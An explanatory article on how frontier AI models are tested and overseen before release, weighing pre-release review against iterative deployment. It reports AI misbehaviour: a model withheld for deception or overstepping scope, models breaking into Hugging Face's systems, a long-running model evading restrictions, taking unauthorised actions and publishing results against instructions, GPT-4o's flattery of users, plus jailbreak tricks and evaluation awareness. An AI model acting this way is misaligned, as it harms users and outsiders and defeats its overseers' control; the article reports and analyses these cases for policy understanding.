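# Oversight and safety research before AI models are released to the public

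## What is decided when an AI model is released, and who decides

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models. The company that builds such a model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release to the public, and also stands to earn money from it. Researchers, politicians and the companies disagree about whether anyone else should have a say, what evidence of safety should be required, and how long a model should be studied before release.

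The decision usually covers both whether to release a model and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deployment decision" for releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service, and includes in it how and under what conditions people get access. For example, a company can release a model to a hundred customers but not to the public, or to the public with some abilities switched off.

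### From training to release

Development begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters until it predicts well what comes next. These parameters, also called weights, are billions of numbers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. The result is essentially a very large file of numbers, which people can copy, steal or publish.

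Further training turns that raw model into something a customer can talk to. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for its chatbot ChatGPT, starting from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from those. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. The company used the second model's scores to adjust the chatbot, and repeated this process several times. It released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November, most of a year after the base model finished training.

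Around this time the company's own staff may begin to use the model for programming or research, while nobody outside the company can buy it. This is called internal deployment. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that companies largely lack formal rules for internal deployment.

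Testing overlaps with all of these stages. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack, or help a person do it. To get a fair result, evaluators have to draw out the model's best performance with tools, careful prompting and sometimes extra training, which is called elicitation. Without it, a test can underestimate what the model can do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make results misleading because the model may behave differently during the test.

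Testers also try out the safeguards that keep a capable model from doing harm: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and limiting access. Filters and access limits restrict what people can do with a model without changing its abilities, so a company can know that a model has a dangerous ability and still consider it fit to release.

The next decision is who can use the model. Many developers begin with selected customers or outside testers. In a staged release, the developer then widens access group by group, making a new decision before each expansion. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. They mainly do so through an app or website, such as ChatGPT, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. API use is less visible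 to the public but very large. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens (the words or pieces of words that such models read and write) a minute.

On both routes, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can tighten a filter overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weights model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies.

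### Where someone can still stop it

Developers delayed or paused work at several stages before release in 2026. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (roughly, how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). It may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

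OpenAI also stopped just short of a general release in late September, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model. Accounts of the reason differ somewhat. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the cancellation to deceptive behaviour. According to Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*, a Macedonian news report, OpenAI said the model too often went outside its set scope. A day later, OpenAI launched a less powerful relative, GPT-6.1 Sol. A decision not to release can therefore apply to one model in a family and leave the rest on schedule.

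After general release, a developer can still withdraw a model that it hosts, unless it has published the weights. Ziosi and colleagues list recall from the market among the proper responses when a new assessment finds the risk unacceptable.

What a stop prevents also matters. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, notes that a waiting period can block use outside the company, use inside it, or the training of the model's next version. A company that calls off a public launch while its engineers keep using the model to build a successor has blocked only outside use.

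In each of these cases, the company made the decision itself. How much credit outsiders should give such restraint is debatable. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The post does accept that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection is stronger for delays to training than for delays to release, because customers can see that a promised model has not appeared but can't see that a training run has been postponed.

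### Two meanings of "human oversight"

The phrase "human oversight" causes confusion because people use it for two jobs that have little in common. In pre-release oversight, people review a model before it is released and can delay the release, attach conditions to it or refuse it. In the other job, people supervise a system that is already running. For example, a radiologist checks an AI program's reading of a scan before acting on it, or a clerk approves each payment that an AI assistant proposes. In aviation, the two jobs are clearly separate. An authority certifies a type of aircraft before any airline may fly it, and a pilot watches the instruments during each flight.

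News coverage often conflates them, or uses the phrase "human oversight" even more loosely. In the headline of *ChatGPT turns 4*, Business Today described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling for "human oversight", but he had written that AI needs limits so that people stay in control. That is a hope about the long-term relationship between people and machines, and someone could share it while still thinking that no outsider should be able to block a product launch.

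Someone supervising a running AI system can catch a bad answer, but only in the conversations or transactions she sees, and by then the model is already in use elsewhere. A pre-release reviewer can stop the release entirely, but has to judge the model before most of its real uses exist. These two kinds of oversight can't replace each other, and a company may have plenty of one and none of the other.

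### The scale of a release: ChatGPT

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022, according to The Free Press Journal's report on the fourth anniversary. OpenAI presented it as a free "research preview" to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. In its launch post, the company said that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, complied with harmful instructions or showed bias, and that it expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material and flag some harmless material. OpenAI invited users to report problems and ran a contest for the best feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in API credit. Altman called the product an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

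The preview grew into one of the most widely used products in the world. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records Altman saying at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025 that it had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million that month. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion by September 2026. These are the company's own counts, and they describe a service rather than any single model, since OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times.

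In 2022 a new model started with no users and gained them over months. A model that OpenAI now adds to its existing website can reach a very large audience within days, which leaves less time to notice a fault while few people are exposed to it. Suppose a fault turns up once in a million conversations, which is rare enough for a careful team of testers to miss. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, the fault will turn up about 1,200 times in the first week. Both people who want more study before release and people who think only use reveals such faults can cite that figure.

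### Three questions and three positions

Much of the dispute over releasing AI models is easier to follow if one asks separately who must agree to a release, what standard the model must meet, and how much it must be studied first. For driving tests, the first two questions are settled, since an examiner who is not the learner's parent marks everyone on the same sheet. Countries differ on the third, with some requiring a minimum number of lessons and others letting learners take the test whenever they feel ready. For AI models all three questions are unsettled, and answering one does not answer the others. An independent examiner with no standard to apply would be guessing, and even a strict standard may be applied leniently if the company assesses its own model.

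Three terms recur in discussions of the standard for release. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place to continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, an engineer makes a safety case for opening a bridge by setting out the loads, calculations and inspection results. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Companies currently write their own thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

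As to who decides and when, most participants start from one of three positions.

- Independent approval before release: a public authority, or a tester independent of the developer, examines the model and can refuse it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation on testing and auditing, and Asianet Newsable reports that under his plan authorities could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.
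- The developer's own decision, with disclosure: the company decides, but it has to record its tests and its reasons so that others can judge them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to give their reasons for going ahead.
- Early and gradual release in order to learn: developers put out weaker models first and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer, a practice that OpenAI named iterative deployment. The aim, in the words of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations.

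Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and OpenAI has at various times endorsed something close to each. It launched ChatGPT on the theory of iterative deployment. Six months later, it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful future systems would probably need an international authority able to inspect them and restrict their deployment, but that models below a high capability threshold should stay free of licences and audits. In an essay of November 2026, it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, but named no outside body to judge the demonstration. These statements are more consistent than they look if the right procedure depends on how capable the model is. Much of the disagreement is then about where to set the threshold and whether today's models have passed it.

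Some critics reject every release option for AI too powerful for people to control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban such systems, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Nobody would be allowed to build them, so there would be no release decision to make.

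## Why many want AI models studied and overseen before release

People give four arguments for studying and overseeing a model before release: some harms are permanent, one flaw reaches every user at once, people who never chose the product bear part of the harm, and competition cuts testing short. Each argument depends on different facts, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Some harms are permanent

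One argument for checking AI models before release is that some harm can't be undone. A company can fix an ordinary fault after customers complain, but it can't bring back someone who has died or make people forget how to build a weapon. The argument assumes that some AI models could contribute to such harm, and that a check before release would prevent at least some of it. If both are true, waiting for complaints is a bad way to discover the danger, since the first complaint may come after the damage.

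Open weights are the clearest case for oversight before release, because nobody can recall them and the safeguards are easy to remove. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites research in which a few extra training examples were enough to get past a model's refusals, for as little as $200. Anyone who publishes weights therefore has to consider what other people could turn the model into. Weights can also get out by accident or theft. CFG gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which spread in 2023 without Meta intending it. A developer can lose control of a model for good this way, though LLaMA was too weak for the loss to be a catastrophe.

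The evidence is more recent for models that stay on the developer's computers. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses Claude Mythos Preview as its main example, a model Anthropic withheld because of the cybersecurity risk. Amodei writes that models like it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow, and thinks the worst of them may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Engineers can usually restore a computer network after an attack, so the argument that harm could be permanent is strongest for biology, where the risk Amodei describes is still a prediction.

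The main objection is that a new model adds little marginal risk if people can already get nearly the same help from an existing one, so holding it back prevents very little. This is persuasive for small improvements, but much less so for the first model with a given ability. CFG concludes that rules should apply before development begins, because a thief can steal a dangerous model before anyone has decided whether to release it.

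### One flaw reaches every user at once

A popular model that misunderstands a drug can give the same bad advice to everyone who asks, while a doctor with the same misunderstanding harms only her own patients. When people consult thousands of independent advisers rather than one widely used model, the advisers' mistakes partly cancel out.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and testing, gives the hypothetical example of several banks using GPT-4 to think about dangers in the economy. The banks might all make the same misjudgement and create a risk to the whole financial system. The document also describes a flaw that people found. GPT-4 sometimes produced images when asked in Morse code, though it refused the same requests in plain English, and anyone who heard about the trick could try it the same day.

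A flaw in a model can also spread through products that seem unrelated. Miriam Vogel, who runs the organisation EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that use it, rather than the companies that build it.

However, a developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for everyone at once, which is far quicker than retraining thousands of doctors. Longer testing might still have missed the flaw. OpenAI credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with being the first to publicly identify the Morse code problem, and CFG notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch.

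But a quick repair only helps when somebody notices the fault. In the banking example, each bank's decision might look sensible on its own, and nobody would have reason to complain until all the decisions went wrong together. Scale is therefore a better reason to check before release for faults that users are unlikely to report than to try to find every fault.

### Other people bear part of the harm

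Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice accepts some risk in return for convenience, but AI models can also harm outsiders who never accepted any risk, such as a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted cyberattack. Economists call such costs externalities. The developer receives the income from an early release but pays for only part of the damage, so a release can be good for the company and bad for society as a whole, even if everyone at the company is honest and careful.

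Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A company with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million. If removing the risk through testing would cost $500 million, the company would lose money by doing it, although society would gain.

A real but much milder case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The break-in shows that a developer's decisions can harm outsiders, though a review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

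Some critics conclude that companies shouldn't judge their own products. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that self-regulation fails when profit and public safety diverge, and that the public now depends on the discretion of a few executives. One of those executives, Anthropic CEO Amodei, also warned that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

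But outside reviewers have skewed incentives too. An official who approves a dangerous model will face a scandal, while hardly anyone will blame him for the benefits people missed because he waited. He may also know less than the company does, a point Amodei accepts and associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Independent experts are also hard to find. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

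Another possible remedy is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, and victims would have to prove which model harmed them. Amodei wants both testing and liability. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would remain liable under his plan even if they had followed the new safety rules.

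### Competition shortens testing

Testing takes time, and a company that releases its model late may lose customers to one that releases early. Every company might prefer that they all test for three months, yet each could gain by stopping after two. Even managers who care about safety face this pressure, and a rule that binds every company could give them the outcome they prefer.

CFG compares this with a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to CFG, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overly cautious next to competitors' vehicles.

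OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It said this was partly out of concern that a race between AI developers would lower safety standards. It also recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect that race. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

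Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a new model for complex reasoning. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure for the short testing time.

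One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If this single anonymous account is right, a one-week test could easily have missed them. OpenAI had also promised to build customised versions of its models to check for misuse, for example by training them on virology data to see whether they could help make a virus more transmissible. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model.

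OpenAI answered that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said there was no agreed way to do the customised tests and its methods were the best it could do. OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released, but said these were "basically identical" to the released version. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

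The contrast between six months and a few days is somewhat misleading. OpenAI's six months included its own work to improve the model as well as testing. The Alignment Research Center, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-4, called its testing up to then "insufficient for many reasons", according to FAS's *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. And some testers had longer than a week with o3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks to study o3 and a smaller model, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. (An AI model compiled most of that list and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes.)

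There is good evidence that short testing periods are common across the industry. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks, although the EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to miclchen, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

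There is less evidence that testing periods keep getting shorter. In miclchen's list, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that August, while the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Competition is probably one reason for shorter testing, since insiders say so, but automation could also shorten testing without making it worse.

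Opponents of regulation reply that binding rules on American companies would let China catch up, an argument that InfoCom attributes to President Trump. In response, Amodei proposes restricting chip exports to China so that American companies keep a lead and have time to be careful. That might work for a while, but it makes the case for slower releases depend on a trade policy that could fail. The case for a common rule is simpler among companies in one country because, as InfoCom reports, Amodei thinks one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

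### The Collingridge dilemma

All four arguments favour acting early, when people know least about what to look for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. A city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but few people could have predicted smog and sprawling suburbs. The problems were obvious by 1960, but by then millions of people needed a car to get to work.

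Both sides of the debate about AI can use the dilemma. Supporters of oversight can argue that someone should examine a model before businesses rely on it, because it will be hard to change afterward. Supporters of early release can argue that examiners won't foresee the important effects, so a limited number of people should use the model while it is still easy to change. Both sides can also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats and tried to seduce users after its launch. CFG takes this as a reason to regulate earlier, but one could equally conclude that only a launch would have revealed the problem, and that the launch did only modest harm.

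Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter may take up 95% of the effort (presumably a figure of speech), while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislatures usually can't revise a law as quickly as a company can revise its own policy.

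Which mistake in this dilemma is worse depends on how quickly the chance to correct a mistake disappears. When a developer publishes a model's weights, that chance disappears at once, which is a strong reason to study the model beforehand. With a hosted chatbot, it shrinks over months or years as people come to rely on the service, so the developer has more room to learn from use.

### From a pause to mandatory testing

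In March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months, a bigger demand than a check before release. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit.

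Later that year, Anderljung and others made a more detailed proposal in "Frontier AI Regulation". They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that such abilities spread quickly. They wanted developers to assess risks before release and accept outside scrutiny, and discussed requiring a licence.

Amodei thought that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to use the extra time to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also thought the risks were too unclear for good legislation, so in 2025 Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that would make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The idea was to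 gather evidence first and write stricter rules when the risks became clearer.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei decided that this point had arrived, and called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the government to have the power to block releases. The main reason he gave was Mythos Preview. By September he also wanted to slow the development of more capable models, because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reported. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says his proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

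Amodei had said all along that stricter rules should follow clearer evidence, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. The weakness of that approach is that the evidence may arrive before governments can put the rules in place. Amodei himself worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

### Do the companies gain from their own warnings?

Some people suspect that AI companies talk about danger out of self-interest. Warnings can advertise how powerful a product is. Expensive testing can also keep out smaller competitors, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control.

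A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026 gives the critics some support. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would override some state laws, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the bill was weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

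Investors didn't seem to mind the prospect of regulation, although one day's trading proves very little. Anthropic's shares were up 8.37% on the day in November when Amodei published his latest proposals and announced the training delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

In Anthropic's defence, the testing requirement in Amodei's June proposal applies only to models above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies. By November he was also asking Congress to let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. More importantly, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Many academics who signed the 2023 letter had no AI product to sell. Mandatory testing would bring outside evaluators business, but that doesn't make their complaints about short deadlines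 false. The companies' interests are a good reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but not to do without testing.

### Where each argument applies

The argument from permanent harm applies to models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, especially if the developer publishes the weights. It hardly applies to a chatbot that gets historical dates wrong. The argument from scale does apply to that chatbot if hundreds of millions of people use it, but not to a specialist tool with 200 users. It applies most to errors that users won't notice.

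Both small and large AI products can harm people who didn't buy them. For example, a small program might help criminals imitate people's voices. But the argument about harm to outsiders doesn't cover customers who understand a product's faults and buy it anyway. Competition matters mainly among companies racing to release frontier models. It explains why they might test too little, but this is a reason for oversight only if more testing would prevent serious harm.

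For many AI products, none of the four arguments applies. For example, if a program that captions old photographs for a small museum confuses two mayors, the museum can correct the caption.

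## Why others say safety is learned by releasing

Since 2023, OpenAI has argued that a developer can't learn everything it needs to know about a model's safety until people use the model. It therefore advocates iterative deployment, or learning from each model it releases, alongside testing. It claims that a company that relies on testing alone will miss important problems, and may end up releasing a very powerful model with little experience of how people use weaker ones.

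### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published the month after GPT-4, that no amount of testing would let it predict all the useful things people would do with its models, or all the ways they would abuse them. When people use a model on OpenAI's own computers, the company can watch for abuse and build defences against what abusers actually do. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using its models to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI couldn't have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies.

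Lessons from releasing one model only help with the next if the two are similar. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) to arrive in a sudden leap. If that were true, developers would learn little about the dangerous model from today's models, and could only practise by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It concludes that people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

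OpenAI thinks the rest of society needs practice too. It wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were relatively low. Altman (2026) similarly writes in *Our principles* that society needs time to understand and adjust to each new level of ability. Schools, for example, could hardly have written homework rules for a chatbot that no teacher or pupil had used.

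Finally, holding a model back delays its benefits. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. He also thought that tight restrictions on models with strong hacking skills had left defenders less time to protect their systems.

This last part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Brockman counted people who ask about their health, not people whose health improves. People can also keep using the old model during a delay, so they miss only the new model's improvements, though these could still be large. Nobody knows in advance how many people a new model will help or harm. If it gave one in 10,000 of those 300 million people an answer that made a real difference to their health, each week of delay would deprive 30,000 people of that answer. But if it also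 had a fault that badly misled one in 5,000, it would harm twice as many people as it helped.

OpenAI also says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. This is a reason to build such models and let researchers study them, but not a reason to sell them to the public.

OpenAI has qualified this argument from the start. In 2023, it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. In that case, according to the 2025 post, OpenAI might give a model only to trusted users, confine it to restricted settings, or release something the model had developed instead of the model itself.

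### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour answers that score well. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

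OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before launch. The results of its offline tests, which use prepared questions and don't involve users, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who spend time talking to each new version felt its behaviour was slightly off.

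The experts mostly raised concerns about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to please users instead of being honest with them. OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against the good results, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

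The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems like deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time.

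The case partly supports OpenAI's argument, since within three days general use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed. But before the launch, the testers had already noticed something, and the company knew about the risk and could have written a test for it. It might have learned the same lesson by taking its own staff more seriously.

The case also shows a weakness in learning from users, because their approval misled OpenAI both in training and in the A/B test. People complain when a chatbot crashes, but they may well give a thumbs-up to one that has flattered them into quitting their jobs. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo decisions people had made on the new one's advice.

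### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

A better example for OpenAI's argument involved no public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

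Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. This model often kept trying, sometimes got around the restriction, and took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. Many safety controls also check one action at a time, which doesn't work well for tasks that last hours or days, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

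OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause the task and alert the user.

Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

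This is close to how iterative deployment is supposed to work. A small group used the model under close observation, and the company stopped when it found problems and turned them into new tests. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the result. The company published no failure rates, the replays couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and the monitor's reports leave out any incidents it missed.

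Some effects of limited use also reached people outside the company. Once, the model published technical results despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI withdrew them quickly, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a harmless, quicker way to train a small language model, but if it had been dangerous, the withdrawal would have come too late.

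OpenAI became more cautious later in 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release outside the company. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Some effects are too rare to show up in a small trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of the company's users showed signs of serious mental distress in a given week. The right-hand column multiplies its percentages by the 800 million weekly users that Altman reported the same month.

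| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are rough estimates. Some people belong in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results considerably. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are ill.

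A small trial would probably have missed these users. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI paid about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its launch in 2022. If 0.15% of people show a given sign in a week, about three in four groups of 200 will include nobody who shows it. How people use a product can also change after its release. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

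In response, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's answers. It estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

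OpenAI needed a very large number of users to measure how common these conversations were, but not to foresee the problem. A psychiatrist could have told the company in 2022 that some of its users would be in crisis, and clinicians could have written test conversations then. OpenAI published these figures almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made the best-known criticism of the company's 2025 post. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage approved of most of the post but objected to its account of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. The post attributed this caution to the old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had been closely involved in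 the discussions, said this belief had played no part. In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each step.

OpenAI's earlier statements support him. In 2024, OpenAI told the US government that it had released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess the model and to evaluate its effects after each stage. It published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment.

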